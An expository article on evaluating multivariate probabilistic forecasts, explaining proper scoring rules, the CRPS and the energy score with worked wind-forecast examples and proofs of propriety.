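# The energy score for multivariate probabilistic forecasts, and what root mean squared error leaves out

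## Point forecasts, probabilistic forecasts and proper scoring rules

The energy score measures the quality of forecasts that give a probability distribution over several quantities at once, such as tomorrow's temperature in ten cities or next year's growth and inflation. Forecasters often report it alongside root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures the error of single predicted values. Two forecasters can have the same RMSE even when only one of them describes its uncertainty well, and the energy score can reflect that difference.

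### One wind, two kinds of forecast

Meteorologists write the wind at a place as a vector (*u*, *v*), where *u* is the speed of the air towards the east and *v* is its speed towards the north. *Ensemble model output statistics for wind vectors* (Schuhen, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting, 2012) works through a forecast for Seattle-Tacoma Airport, made 48 hours ahead for 20 October 2008. One possible point forecast was (0.84, 0.05) in metres per second, a light wind from the west. A point forecast is a single predicted value or vector with no stated uncertainty, and a forecaster who issues only point forecasts is a deterministic forecaster. The observed wind was (1.45, −0.53), about 0.8 metres per second away from the forecast.

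A vector of point forecasts doesn't show how large an error to expect, so a reader can't tell whether a miss of 0.8 was lucky or whether a miss of 5 would have been very unusual. Many decisions depend on the likely size of the error. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of health authorities planning hospital capacity, who need to know how far case numbers might stray from the central estimate.

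The University of Washington's forecasting system ran a weather model eight times, starting from the analyses of different weather centres around the world, and so produced eight wind vectors. Such a set of sampled outcomes is called an ensemble, and each sample is a member. The ensemble represents a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to the winds that might occur. Taken literally, it puts one eighth of the probability on each vector. Schuhen and colleagues corrected for the system's past errors and replaced the ensemble with a smooth distribution, a two-dimensional normal. Its mean is the vector (0.84, 0.05) above, and its variances are 1.99 for *u* and 4.00 for *v*. The actual miss was small compared with the root mean square distance of a draw from the mean, which is √(1.99 + 4.00), or about 2.4 metres per second.

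The distribution of a single coordinate is called a marginal. In the Seattle forecast, the marginal of *u* is normal with mean 0.84 and standard deviation 1.4, and the marginal of *v* is normal with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 2.0. The marginals do not describe how *u* and *v* vary together, which is called the dependence structure. Here a correlation of 0.33 describes it: if the air moves east faster than expected, it probably also moves north faster than expected. Randomly reassigning the eight members' *v* values among their *u* values would break the original pairing but leave both marginals unchanged, so the marginals do not determine the dependence structure.

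Dependence matters whenever a decision is based on several quantities. *Probabilistic Wind Vector Forecasting Using Ensembles and Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sloughter, Gneiting and Raftery, 2013) gives the example of the total energy from several wind farms in a region. If the farms tend to produce less than forecast on the same days, the total is far more uncertain than if their errors cancel, and no forecast for a single farm contains that information. *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* (Leutbecher and Baran, 2024) lists other cases, in which the quantities are one variable at several locations or time steps, or several different variables, and need not form a physical vector.

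### RMSE, calibration and sharpness

Suppose a forecaster issues vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ on $n$ occasions and the outcomes are $y_1,\dots,y_n$. Then

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-y_i\rVert^2},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is ordinary straight-line distance. For an ensemble, the usual choice of $x_i$ is the ensemble mean. Because of the squaring, one miss of 4 counts as much as sixteen misses of 1. Sloughter and colleagues computed this number for each of the eight Washington members separately, over the Pacific Northwest, and got between 8.45 and 8.76 knots (a knot is about half a metre per second). Removing systematic errors by regression brought the range down to 7.26–7.55. Only the predicted points enter the formula. An ensemble that scatters widely around its mean and one that hardly scatters at all get the same RMSE if their means agree.

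To judge a whole distribution, forecasters look at two further properties, calibration and sharpness. Calibration is the statistical agreement between forecast probabilities and outcomes. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them occur. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are. Unlike calibration, it can be measured without knowing the outcomes.

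Sloughter and colleagues' results for wind speed show that a forecast can give narrow intervals without being reliable. If eight ensemble members and the outcome all come from the same distribution, the outcome is equally likely to take any of nine ranks among them, so it should lie between the lowest and highest member seven times in nine, or 77.8% of the time. The raw ensemble's intervals averaged 5.4 knots wide but contained the outcome only 42.7% of the time. Climatology, a forecast taken from the overall record of past winds, reached 77.8% with intervals 13.0 knots wide. The ensemble as statistically corrected by Sloughter and colleagues reached 69.4% with intervals 9.2 knots wide. Its coverage was much closer to the target than the raw ensemble's, and its intervals were much narrower than climatology's.

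Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, turned this trade-off into a principle: a forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. A toy example of theirs explains the order of the two. Each day the state of the atmosphere is a number $\mu$, itself normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is then normal with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. One forecaster observes $\mu$ and issues exactly that second distribution. This is the ideal forecast, the true distribution of the outcome given the available information. A second forecaster ignores $\mu$ and issues the same normal with mean 0 and variance 2 every day. Over a long run the second forecaster's probabilities also match the frequencies, so a check of those frequencies cannot separate the two. But the ideal forecast has half the variance. Gneiting and colleagues conjecture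 that, given a strong enough notion of calibration, maximising sharpness leads to the ideal forecast in general. They state this loosely on purpose and do not prove it. (Practical tests of calibration have problems of their own, and come later.)

### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule is a function $S(F,y)$ that assigns a single number, the score, to a predictive distribution $F$ and the outcome $y$. To rank forecasters, we average each forecaster's scores over many occasions and prefer the one with the better average.

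Papers differ on whether a higher or lower score is better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the standard reference, treat scores as rewards, so higher is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that most later work treats them as penalties. From here on, lower is better, and Gneiting and Raftery's formulas appear with their signs reversed.

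Some perfectly reasonable-looking scores pay a forecaster to lie. Take the question of whether it will rain, with $y=1$ for rain and $y=0$ for none, and let $f$ be the stated probability of rain. One might charge the forecaster $|f-y|$, the gap between the stated probability and what happened. Suppose the forecaster believes that the chance is 70%. The expected penalty is then

$$0.7\,(1-f)+0.3\,f=0.7-0.4f,$$

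which keeps falling as $f$ rises. The best report is 100%. The Brier score, $(f-y)^2$, changes only the exponent, and with it the incentive:

| Stated chance of rain | Expected absolute penalty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Glenn Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game, in 1950. The Brier score is named after him.

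The general definition uses the expected score. If the outcome really has distribution $G$ and the forecaster issues $F$, write $S(F,G)$ for the average of $S(F,Y)$ over draws $Y$ from $G$. The scoring rule is proper if

$$S(G,G)\le S(F,G)\quad\text{for all }F\text{ and }G,$$

so that no report beats the truth on average. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when $F=G$, so that no other report even ties. Since a forecaster's best judgement of $G$ is whatever distribution it believes, a strictly proper rule makes honesty the only optimal policy. The gap between proper and strictly proper is wider than it may look. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the squared distance from the outcome to the mean of $F$ is a proper score but not a strictly proper one: every distribution with the right mean does equally well.

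Adding the forecast's variance to that squared distance penalizes vagueness, but the resulting score is improper. If the forecast for a single quantity has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the score is $(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$, where lower is better. Statisticians have used it to choose between models, under the name predictive model choice criterion. If the true variance is $\sigma_0^2$, a forecaster who reports the true distribution has an expected score of $2\sigma_0^2$, half from the squared error and half from the stated variance. A forecaster who puts all the probability on the true mean has an expected score of only $\sigma_0^2$. The score also equals the average squared error of draws from the forecast, so anyone who grades an ensemble by averaging the squared errors of its members is using this score and favoring ensembles with no spread.

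Gneiting and Raftery tested six scores on 16,015 real forecasts of sea-level pressure from an earlier, five-member Washington ensemble. They turned each ensemble into a normal distribution around its mean, with a standard deviation of $r$ times that of the members, and found the $r$ that gave the best result under each score. The ensemble was clearly overconfident, because the RMSE of its mean was 3.30 millibars and the typical standard deviation among its members was only 2.13. One would therefore expect the best $r$ to be somewhere near 1.55. Under the four proper scores, the best $r$ ranged from 1.62 to 2.41. The two improper scores were the predictive density at the outcome and the probability that the forecast gave to the two-millibar window around the outcome. Under these, the best $r$ was 0.05 and 0.02 respectively, which would shrink an already overconfident ensemble almost to a single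 point. Meteorologists had used the second of these improper scores to assess ensembles.

### What the forecaster can and cannot help

Even the ideal forecast of rain at 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and nobody with the same information can do better. Any proper rule allows this unavoidable part to be separated from the rest:

$$S(F,G)=\underbrace{S(G,G)}_{\text{entropy }H(G)}+\underbrace{S(F,G)-S(G,G)}_{\text{divergence }d(F,G)}.$$

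The entropy is the expected score of the true distribution. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) describes it as the average ability of a distribution to forecast outcomes drawn from itself. The divergence is how much worse the expected score is when the forecaster issues $F$ instead of the true distribution $G$. Propriety means that the divergence is never negative, and under a strictly proper rule it is zero only for $F=G$. It is not symmetric in general, so issuing $F$ when the truth is $G$ can worsen the expected score more than issuing $G$ when the truth is $F$.

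For the Brier score, with true probability $p$ and stated probability $f$, the split is

$$p(1-p)+(p-f)^2.$$

In the rain example the first term is 0.21, and a stated 90% adds $0.2^2=0.04$, which gives the 0.25 in the table.

When two forecasters face the same cases, the entropy is the same for both, so the expected difference in their scores equals the difference in their divergences. When they face different cases, the entropy can differ too, and a mediocre forecaster in a calm valley can easily have a lower average score than an excellent one on a stormy coast. Gneiting and Raftery therefore warn against comparing scores across different sets of situations. This reasoning also assumes that the forecast does not influence the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies the case where it does. A forecaster can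 then improve its score by steering events towards outcomes with lower entropy, which are easier to predict.

### The logarithmic score and its need for a density

The best-known strictly proper alternative to scores based on distance is the logarithmic score. For a forecast with density $f$ (probability per unit of length, area or volume) it is

$$-\log f(y).$$

The entropy of the logarithmic score is Shannon's entropy, and its divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Minimising the score over a set of data is equivalent to maximum likelihood, the most widely used method of fitting distributions. When there are more than two possible outcomes, it is also essentially the only proper score that depends solely on the probability or density assigned to the observed outcome.

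The true distribution has the best expected score under any proper score, but different proper scores can rank other forecasts differently. Suppose that the true chance of rain is 10%, and that one forecaster says 0% and another 25%. The Brier divergences are 0.01 and 0.0225, so the first forecaster does better. Under the logarithmic score, the first forecaster has an infinite expected penalty, since it will sometimes rain, while the second loses about 0.07 relative to the true forecast. Which ranking is right depends on how much harm it does to call a possible event impossible. The logarithmic score's heavy penalty for outcomes given little or no probability also explains why the best $r$ in the pressure data was largest under that score. In some cases the five members nearly coincided, and the outcome fell where the narrow normal had almost no density.

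The logarithmic score works well for the smooth Seattle forecast. The fitted normal has a density of about 0.049 at the observed wind, which gives a score of 3.02. Schuhen and colleagues also fitted a version with data from the whole region rather than the airport alone. It was less sharp, its mean was further from the outcome, and its score is 3.49.

The raw ensemble, however, has no density. It puts probability one eighth on each of eight points, and a measured wind will almost never coincide with one of them. Taken literally, the ensemble gave the outcome probability zero, so the logarithmic penalty is infinite. The penalty is also infinite for a much worse ensemble and for any point forecast that is not exactly right, so a miss of 0.8 metres per second gets the same penalty as a miss of 20.

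To use the score anyway, one has to build a density or a set of probabilities from the members, and the result depends on the method. A common method places a small smooth bump on every member and adds the bumps up. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, warn that if the outcome lands in the tail of the sample, the score can depend heavily on the chosen width of the bumps.

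Sorting the members into bins avoids the bumps, but the resulting score may not be proper. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes a contest on forecasting deaths in armed conflict. The organisers resampled every forecast to 1,000 draws and added one draw for each of 11 possible outcomes, so that no outcome had probability zero. They concede that the binned score is no longer proper, because an entrant could gain by shifting samples towards the most likely bins.

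A third option is to fit a normal distribution with the ensemble's own mean and covariance, as Leutbecher and Baran do. Even if the members come from the true distribution, their sample mean and covariance are noisy, and the noise raises the expected score, especially when there are few members. For a two-component wind vector, the excess according to Leutbecher and Baran's formula is about 0.73 with eight members and 0.03 with a hundred. The excess with eight members is larger than the gap between the two Seattle forecasts above. They also derive a correction, which brought the scores of ensembles of 8 to 100 members very close together on forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. But the correction assumes normality, and it works only if the number of members exceeds the number of coordinates by more than two. It therefore can't be used for a map with thousands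 of grid points and fifty members.

The logarithmic score can cause problems even when the forecast has a real density. Gneiting and Raftery recall a 2005 forecasting contest in which the recorded outcomes could take only certain discrete values, so entrants could improve their scores by placing tall, thin spikes of density on those values. Forecasters could do the same with airport wind speeds, which observers round to whole knots. The logarithmic score also gives no credit for probability placed near the outcome but not on it, which seems harsh when a wind forecast misses by half a knot.

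Scores based on distance, such as the continuous ranked probability score for a single quantity and the energy score for several, don't require a density. They can be computed directly from the eight Seattle vectors or from a deterministic forecaster's single vector.

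## From the continuous ranked probability score to the energy score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades a forecast of a single real number, for example the eastward wind *u* in the Seattle forecast. Let $F(x)$ be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $x$. This function is the cumulative distribution of the forecast, and it climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases. For a forecaster who had known the outcome $y$ in advance, it would have been a step: 0 below $y$, and 1 from $y$ onwards. The CRPS is the squared gap between the forecast's curve and that step, added up along the whole line:

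$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\bigr)^2\,dx,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}$ equals 1 if $y\le x$ and 0 otherwise.

An ensemble with two members, 0 and 2, has a cumulative distribution of one half between them. If the outcome is 1, the gap is one half on both sides of the outcome, and the CRPS is the squared gap times the length, 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. If the outcome is 5, the gap is also 1 from 2 to 5, which adds 3 for a total of 3.5.

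### A Brier score for every threshold

At any fixed threshold $x$ there is a yes-or-no event, "the wind is at most $x$", to which the forecast gives probability $F(x)$. The squared gap at $x$ is the Brier score for that event. So the CRPS is the sum of the Brier scores over all possible thresholds, and its strict propriety follows from theirs. If the outcome really has cumulative distribution $G$, adding up the Brier score's entropy and divergence over the thresholds gives

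$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,G)=\int G(x)\bigl(1-G(x)\bigr)\,dx+\int\bigl(F(x)-G(x)\bigr)^2\,dx.$$

The last integral is zero only if the two curves coincide. The argument requires the other integral to be finite, which it is whenever $G$ has a finite mean. The CRPS of a wind forecast is in metres per second because the Brier score has no unit and $dx$ is in metres per second.

Gneiting (2004), in *Assessing Probabilistic Forecasts of Continuous Weather Variables*, calls the score's origins unclear and lists three candidates from 1976 to 1985.

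### The same score written with distances

The distance between two numbers $a$ and $b$ is the length of the stretch between them. That stretch consists of the thresholds $x$ that lie above one of the two numbers but not above the other, so

$$|a-b|=\int\bigl(\mathbf 1\{a\le x\}-\mathbf 1\{b\le x\}\bigr)^2dx.$$

Let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent draws from the forecast $F$. Put $X$ and $y$ into this identity and take the expectation, then do the same with $X$ and $X'$:

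$$E|X-y|=\int\bigl(F(x)-2F(x)\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}+\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\bigr)dx,$$

$$\tfrac12E|X-X'|=\int\bigl(F(x)-F(x)^2\bigr)dx.$$

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one leaves $F(x)^2-2F(x)\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}+\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}$ under the integral, and that is exactly the squared gap. Hence

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|.$$

For the ensemble {0, 2} and the outcome 1, the mean distance from the members to the outcome is 1. Two independent draws from the ensemble differ by 2 half of the time and are equal otherwise, so the mean distance between them is also 1. The score is 1 − ½ × 1 = 0.5, as before.

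The factor ½ looks arbitrary, but no other value would do. Suppose that the outcome is normal with standard deviation 1, that the forecaster knows its mean, and that the forecaster issues a normal with standard deviation $s$. With a general factor $c$ in place of ½, the expected score is

$$\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\bigl(\sqrt{s^2+1}-c\sqrt2\,s\bigr).$$

For $c=\tfrac12$, the expected score is lowest at $s=1$, the honest report. The minimum is at about $s=0.69$ for $c=0.4$ and about $s=1.60$ for $c=0.6$. With $c=0$ the best report is a single point, and with $c=1$ the expected score falls without limit as the reported uncertainty grows.

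For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ the expectations have a closed form. With $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$, and with $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ for the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\Bigl[z\bigl(2\Phi(z)-1\bigr)+2\varphi(z)-\tfrac1{\sqrt\pi}\Bigr].$$

The Seattle forecast for *u* had mean 0.84 and standard deviation 1.41, and the observed value was 1.45. So $z=0.43$, the bracketed term is 0.145 + 0.727 − 0.564 = 0.307, and the CRPS is 0.43 metres per second. For *v*, with mean 0.05, standard deviation 2.00 and observed value −0.53, the same formula gives a CRPS of 0.53 metres per second.

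Gneiting notes that the CRPS grows linearly with the size of the miss, whereas the logarithmic score of a normal forecast grows with its square. Had *u* been 20 metres per second away from the forecast mean, the CRPS would have been about 19.2 and the logarithmic score about 102. Because the forecast's stated spread is 1.41, its CRPS can't fall below 0.33, even if the outcome hits the mean exactly.

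If the forecast is a single point $x$, then $X$ and $X'$ both equal $x$, the spread term is zero, and the CRPS is the absolute error $|x-y|$. The point forecast for *u* therefore scores 0.61, against 0.43 for the full distribution. This allows deterministic and probabilistic forecasts to be compared on one scale, as in a case study in Gneiting's talk of wind speeds two hours ahead at a wind farm on the Oregon–Washington border. One of the methods was persistence, which predicts that the wind will stay as it is now. In November 2003 its mean absolute error, and therefore its mean CRPS, was 1.51 metres per second, slightly better than the mean absolute error of 1.53 for point forecasts from a standard time-series model. But the same model's predictive distributions had a mean CRPS of 1.10, an advantage over persistence that can't have come from better central values.

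### Several quantities at once

The two forms of the CRPS are equivalent in one dimension, but the form with distances is easier to extend to vectors. In the integral over thresholds, $F(x_1,x_2)$ becomes the probability that both outcomes stay below their thresholds. As $x_1$ grows, the condition on the first coordinate drops out but the gap for the second remains, so the integral is infinite unless the second marginal is perfect. Gneiting and Raftery avoid this by weighting the thresholds, which gives a strictly proper score for suitable weights, but someone has to choose those weights. The form with distances doesn't need them. *The energy distance for ensemble and scenario reduction* (2020), which compares measures of how far apart two distributions are, likewise finds distances between points better suited to higher dimensions than distances between cumulative distribution functions.

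The energy score replaces the absolute values with straight-line distances between vectors:

$$\mathrm{ES}(F,y)=E\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12E\lVert X-X'\rVert.$$

Again $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The general version raises both distances to a power $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 2,

$$\mathrm{ES}_\beta(F,y)=E\lVert X-y\rVert^\beta-\tfrac12E\lVert X-X'\rVert^\beta,$$

and $\beta=1$ is the standard choice. It keeps the unit of the data, and with one coordinate it gives back the CRPS. From here on "energy score" means $\beta=1$ unless another value appears.

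The energy score of a point forecast $x$ is $\lVert x-y\rVert$, its distance from the outcome $y$. For the Seattle point forecast, this is 0.84 metres per second.

### Why the true distribution scores best

The energy score is proper because it is an average of CRPS values, and the CRPS is proper. Let the direction $\theta$ be a vector of length 1. The projection of a vector $v$ on that direction is the number $\theta\cdot v$. For example, the projection of a wind vector on the north-east direction is the wind's speed towards the north-east.

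Now average $|\theta\cdot v|$ over all directions $\theta$, each equally likely. The result can't depend on where $v$ points, since turning $v$ only changes which direction contributes which value. And it doubles when $v$ doubles. It must therefore be a fixed fraction of the length of $v$, so

$$\lVert v\rVert=C_d\cdot\operatorname*{average}_{\theta}|\theta\cdot v|,$$

with a constant $C_d$ that depends only on the number of coordinates $d$. In the plane the average of $|\cos|$ over a full turn is $2/\pi$, which makes $C_2=\pi/2$. In three dimensions $C_3=2$.

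Apply this to $v=X-y$ and to $v=X-X'$, take expectations, and change the order of the averages. Write $F_\theta$ for the distribution of $\theta\cdot X$, the forecast for the projection. Then

$$\mathrm{ES}(F,y)=C_d\cdot\operatorname*{average}_{\theta}\;\mathrm{CRPS}(F_\theta,\theta\cdot y).$$

The projections of a normal vector are themselves normal, so for the Seattle forecast the closed form of the CRPS applies in every direction. Four directions give nearly the whole answer:

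| Direction | Forecast mean | Standard deviation | Observed | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.84 | 1.41 | 1.45 | 0.43 |
| North-east | 0.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| North | 0.05 | 2.00 | −0.53 | 0.53 |
| North-west | −0.56 | 1.44 | −1.40 | 0.53 |

Their average is 0.49, and multiplying it by $\pi/2$ gives an energy score of 0.77 metres per second. Adding the four directions in between changes this by less than 0.001. The point forecast alone scored 0.84.

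Suppose now that the outcome has distribution $G$. In each direction the expected CRPS is lowest when the forecaster issues $G_\theta$, the true distribution of the projection. A forecaster who issues $G$ gets every projection right at once, so no other forecast can have a lower average. This proves that the energy score is proper. The formula for the expected CRPS also tells us how much a wrong forecast loses:

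$$\mathrm{ES}(F,G)-\mathrm{ES}(G,G)=C_d\cdot\operatorname*{average}_{\theta}\int\bigl(F_\theta(x)-G_\theta(x)\bigr)^2dx.$$

Strict propriety takes one more step. If the loss is zero, $F$ and $G$ have the same projection in almost every direction, and in fact in every direction, because projections change continuously as the direction turns. A theorem of Cramér and Wold then implies $F=G$: the one-dimensional projections of a distribution determine it completely. The proof is short. The function

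$$\phi_F(t)=E\,e^{i\,t\cdot X},$$

which statisticians call the characteristic function of $F$, determines $F$. To compute it at a vector $t$, one needs only the distribution of the number $t\cdot X$, which is a projection times a constant. Knowing all the projections therefore means knowing $\phi_F$, and with it $F$. The whole argument requires finite means, since otherwise the expectations in the score may not exist.

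Huang and Huo (2017), in *An Efficient and Distribution-Free Two-Sample Test Based on Energy Statistics*, prove both the averaging formula and the statement about projections, with the general constant $C_d=\sqrt\pi\,\Gamma(\tfrac{d+1}2)/\Gamma(\tfrac d2)$. (The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions.) They wanted a faster test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. Comparing $N$ points pair by pair takes on the order of $N^2$ steps. For points on a line, sorting reduces this to about $N\log N$, so they project the data onto random directions and average the results.

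### Why adding up CRPS values is not enough

A simpler way to grade a vector forecast would be to add up the CRPS of each coordinate. That sum uses only the directions along the axes, so it depends only on the forecast's marginals.

Imagine two wind farms, each of which will produce either one unit more than usual (+1) or one unit less (−1), with equal chances. According to forecast A the farms always move together, so only (1, 1) and (−1, −1) can occur. Forecast B treats them as independent and gives each of the four combinations a quarter. The marginals agree, and each coordinate has a CRPS of 1 − ½ = 0.5 whatever happens. The energy scores differ:

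| Outcome | Sum of CRPS, A | Sum of CRPS, B | Energy score, A | Energy score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both farms high | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| One high, one low | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 0.85 |

If the farms move together, only the upper row or its mirror image (both low) occurs, and A always gets the better score. The farms' total output is always +2 or −2 under A but is 0 half of the time under B. This total is, up to a constant factor, the projection onto the diagonal. Unlike the sum of CRPS values, the energy score includes that direction.

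Perfect dependence is an extreme case. In the Seattle forecast, replacing the correlation of 0.33 with zero leaves the sum of the two CRPS values at 0.97 and lowers the energy score only from 0.769 to 0.760. If 0.33 was the right correlation, the worse forecast gets the better score, because on that day *u* came out above its forecast and *v* below, which a positive correlation makes less likely. Propriety concerns average scores, so a single outcome can favour the worse forecast. The fact that the energy score responds to a wrong correlation does not establish how strongly it responds on average.

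### Characteristic functions and the exponent

The proof by projections covers $\beta=1$. For the other exponents there is a formula that writes a power of a distance as a sum of waves:

$$\lVert v\rVert^\beta=2c\int\frac{1-\cos(t\cdot v)}{\lVert t\rVert^{d+\beta}}\,dt.$$

The integral runs over all vectors $t$, and $c$ is a positive constant that depends on $\beta$ and $d$. Substituting this for both distances in the energy score and collecting terms gives the form in which Gneiting and Raftery state it:

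$$\mathrm{ES}_\beta(F,y)=c\int\frac{\bigl|\phi_F(t)-e^{i\,t\cdot y}\bigr|^2}{\lVert t\rVert^{d+\beta}}\,dt,\qquad c=\frac{\beta\,2^{\beta-2}\,\Gamma(\tfrac{d+\beta}2)}{\pi^{d/2}\,\Gamma(1-\tfrac\beta2)}.$$

Since $e^{i\,t\cdot y}$ is the characteristic function of a forecast that puts all its probability on the outcome, this is again a squared difference between the forecast and a perfect one. For $d=1$ and $\beta=1$ the constant is $1/(2\pi)$. When the truth is $G$, the expected loss from issuing $F$ instead of $G$ has the same form, with $\phi_G(t)$ in place of $e^{i\,t\cdot y}$. It is zero only if the two characteristic functions agree, so the score is strictly proper for every $\beta$ between 0 and 2, provided that $E\lVert X\rVert^\beta$ is finite.

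The wave formula also explains the limits on $\beta$. The integral converges near $t=0$ only if $\beta<2$, because the numerator shrinks like $\lVert t\rVert^2$ there, and it converges far from zero only if $\beta>0$. *From Kinetic Theory to AI* (2025), a review of such measures, observes that with exponent 0 the distance between any two distributions is zero, and that with exponent 2 it depends only on the distance between their means.

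Small $t$ correspond to broad features of a distribution, such as its location and width, and large $t$ to fine detail. Inside the range, the weight $\lVert t\rVert^{-(d+\beta)}$ falls off faster for larger $\beta$, so a larger exponent puts relatively more weight on the broad features. A smaller exponent is useful when forecasts have very heavy tails. The Cauchy distribution, for example, has no mean, so with $\beta=1$ both expectations in the score are infinite and their difference is undefined. With $\beta=\tfrac12$ both are finite. In one dimension the threshold integral also works for a Cauchy forecast, because it never splits the score into two infinite parts. For ordinary data there seems to be little reason to depart from $\beta=1$. *The energy distance for ensemble and scenario reduction* calls it the natural candidate for applications, because the result then scales in proportion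 to the data.

### Other ways of measuring distance

Straight-line distance is not the only one that works. Gneiting and Raftery prove a general theorem about scores of the form

$$S(F,y)=E\,g(X,y)-\tfrac12E\,g(X,X'),$$

where $g(x,x')$ is some measure of how different two outcomes are. The score is proper if $g$ is nonnegative, continuous and a negative definite kernel. The last condition means that $g$ is symmetric and that, for any points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and any numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ that add up to zero,

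$$\sum_{i,j}a_ia_j\,g(x_i,x_j)\le0.$$

For forecasts on finitely many points, this condition is equivalent to propriety. Let the forecast put probabilities $f_i$ on the points $x_i$, and let the true probabilities be $g_i$. The differences $a_i=f_i-g_i$ add up to zero, and a line of algebra shows that the expected loss from the wrong forecast is $-\tfrac12\sum a_ia_j\,g(x_i,x_j)$. The condition on the kernel $g$ makes this loss nonnegative, so no false forecast beats the truth on average. Conversely, as Gneiting and Raftery point out, a kernel that violates the condition produces an improper score.

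Scores of this form are called kernel scores. With outcomes 0 and 1, one unit apart, the formula gives the Brier score. If the forecast probability is $f$ and the event occurs, the score is $(1-f)-f(1-f)=(1-f)^2$. Gneiting and Raftery also treat angles, where $g$ is the shorter distance around the circle, so wind directions of 350° and 10° are 20° apart.

For vectors, the distance can take the form $\lVert x\rVert_\alpha=(\sum_i|x_i|^\alpha)^{1/\alpha}$, again raised to a power $\beta$. Straight-line distance is the case $\alpha=2$. In three or more dimensions, the kernel is negative definite exactly when $\alpha\le2$ and $\beta\le\alpha$. In the limit $\alpha=\infty$, the distance is the largest coordinate difference, which gives a proper score for two coordinates when $\beta\le1$ but an improper score for three.

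Waghmare and Ziegel say that these variants are strictly proper for every $\alpha$ below 2 and every $\beta$ up to and including $\alpha$, but this is false when $\alpha=\beta=1$. The distance is then the sum of the absolute coordinate differences, so by linearity of expectation the score is the sum of the coordinates' CRPS values. The two wind-farm forecasts above get the same score, so it is proper but not strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery claim only that the score is proper here.

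### Energy distance and the origin of the name

If the outcome $Y$ has distribution $G$ and the forecast is $F$, the expected loss from not issuing $G$ is

$$\mathrm{ES}(F,G)-\mathrm{ES}(G,G)=E\lVert X-Y\rVert-\tfrac12E\lVert X-X'\rVert-\tfrac12E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert,$$

where $Y'$ is a second independent draw from $G$. Twice this quantity is the square of the energy distance between $F$ and $G$:

$$D^2(F,G)=2E\lVert X-Y\rVert-E\lVert X-X'\rVert-E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert.$$

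*Tests for multivariate normality* (2020) gives this definition and notes that $D$ is a metric, so it is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality, and is zero only for identical distributions. Some papers, including Huang and Huo's, call $D^2$ the energy distance instead. In one dimension, $D^2$ is twice the integral $\int(F-G)^2dx$, which *Energy distance and evolution problems* (2025) calls the Cramér distance. The energy score is half the squared energy distance between the forecast and a distribution with all its probability on the outcome.

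For the two wind-farm forecasts, $D^2$ is 2 × 1.707 − 1.414 − 1.707 = 0.293. Half of that is 0.146, the gap between 0.71 and 0.85 in the table before rounding. By symmetry, a forecaster who issues A when B is true also loses 0.146 on average. Most proper scores, including the logarithmic score, lack this symmetry. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, kernel scores are the only proper scores that have it.

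The word "energy" comes from an analogy with Newton's gravitational potential energy, which also depends only on the distances between bodies. Gábor Székely introduced the idea in lectures in the mid-1980s, treating observations as the bodies. *Energy statistics*, by Székely and Rizzo, describes the resulting methods as statistics based on distances. These methods mostly served to test hypotheses. One such test checks whether data are normal by measuring the energy distance between the sample and a normal distribution.

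In *On a new multivariate two-sample test*, Baringhaus and Franz (2004) proposed a test of whether two samples have the same distribution. Its statistic is the distances between points of different samples minus half the distances between points of the same sample. The paper also contains the identity that turns the threshold form of the CRPS into the distance form.

Forecasters had used the CRPS for decades when the connection appeared in print in September 2004, in the first version of Gneiting and Raftery's report. That month, Gneiting also presented the distance form at a workshop on forecast verification, crediting Székely's results, and described the CRPS as a special case of a new score, the energy score. Statisticians were already using the formula to compare two samples, and Gneiting and Raftery applied it to a forecast and a single outcome.

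### Axes, units and weights

Shifting or rotating the forecast and the outcome together leaves all distances between them unchanged. The energy score of the Seattle forecast is therefore 0.77 whether the meteorologist records the wind along east and north axes or along and across a runway that points north-east. The sum of CRPS values, however, depends on the axes. It is 0.97 with east and north axes and 0.99 with north-east and north-west axes.

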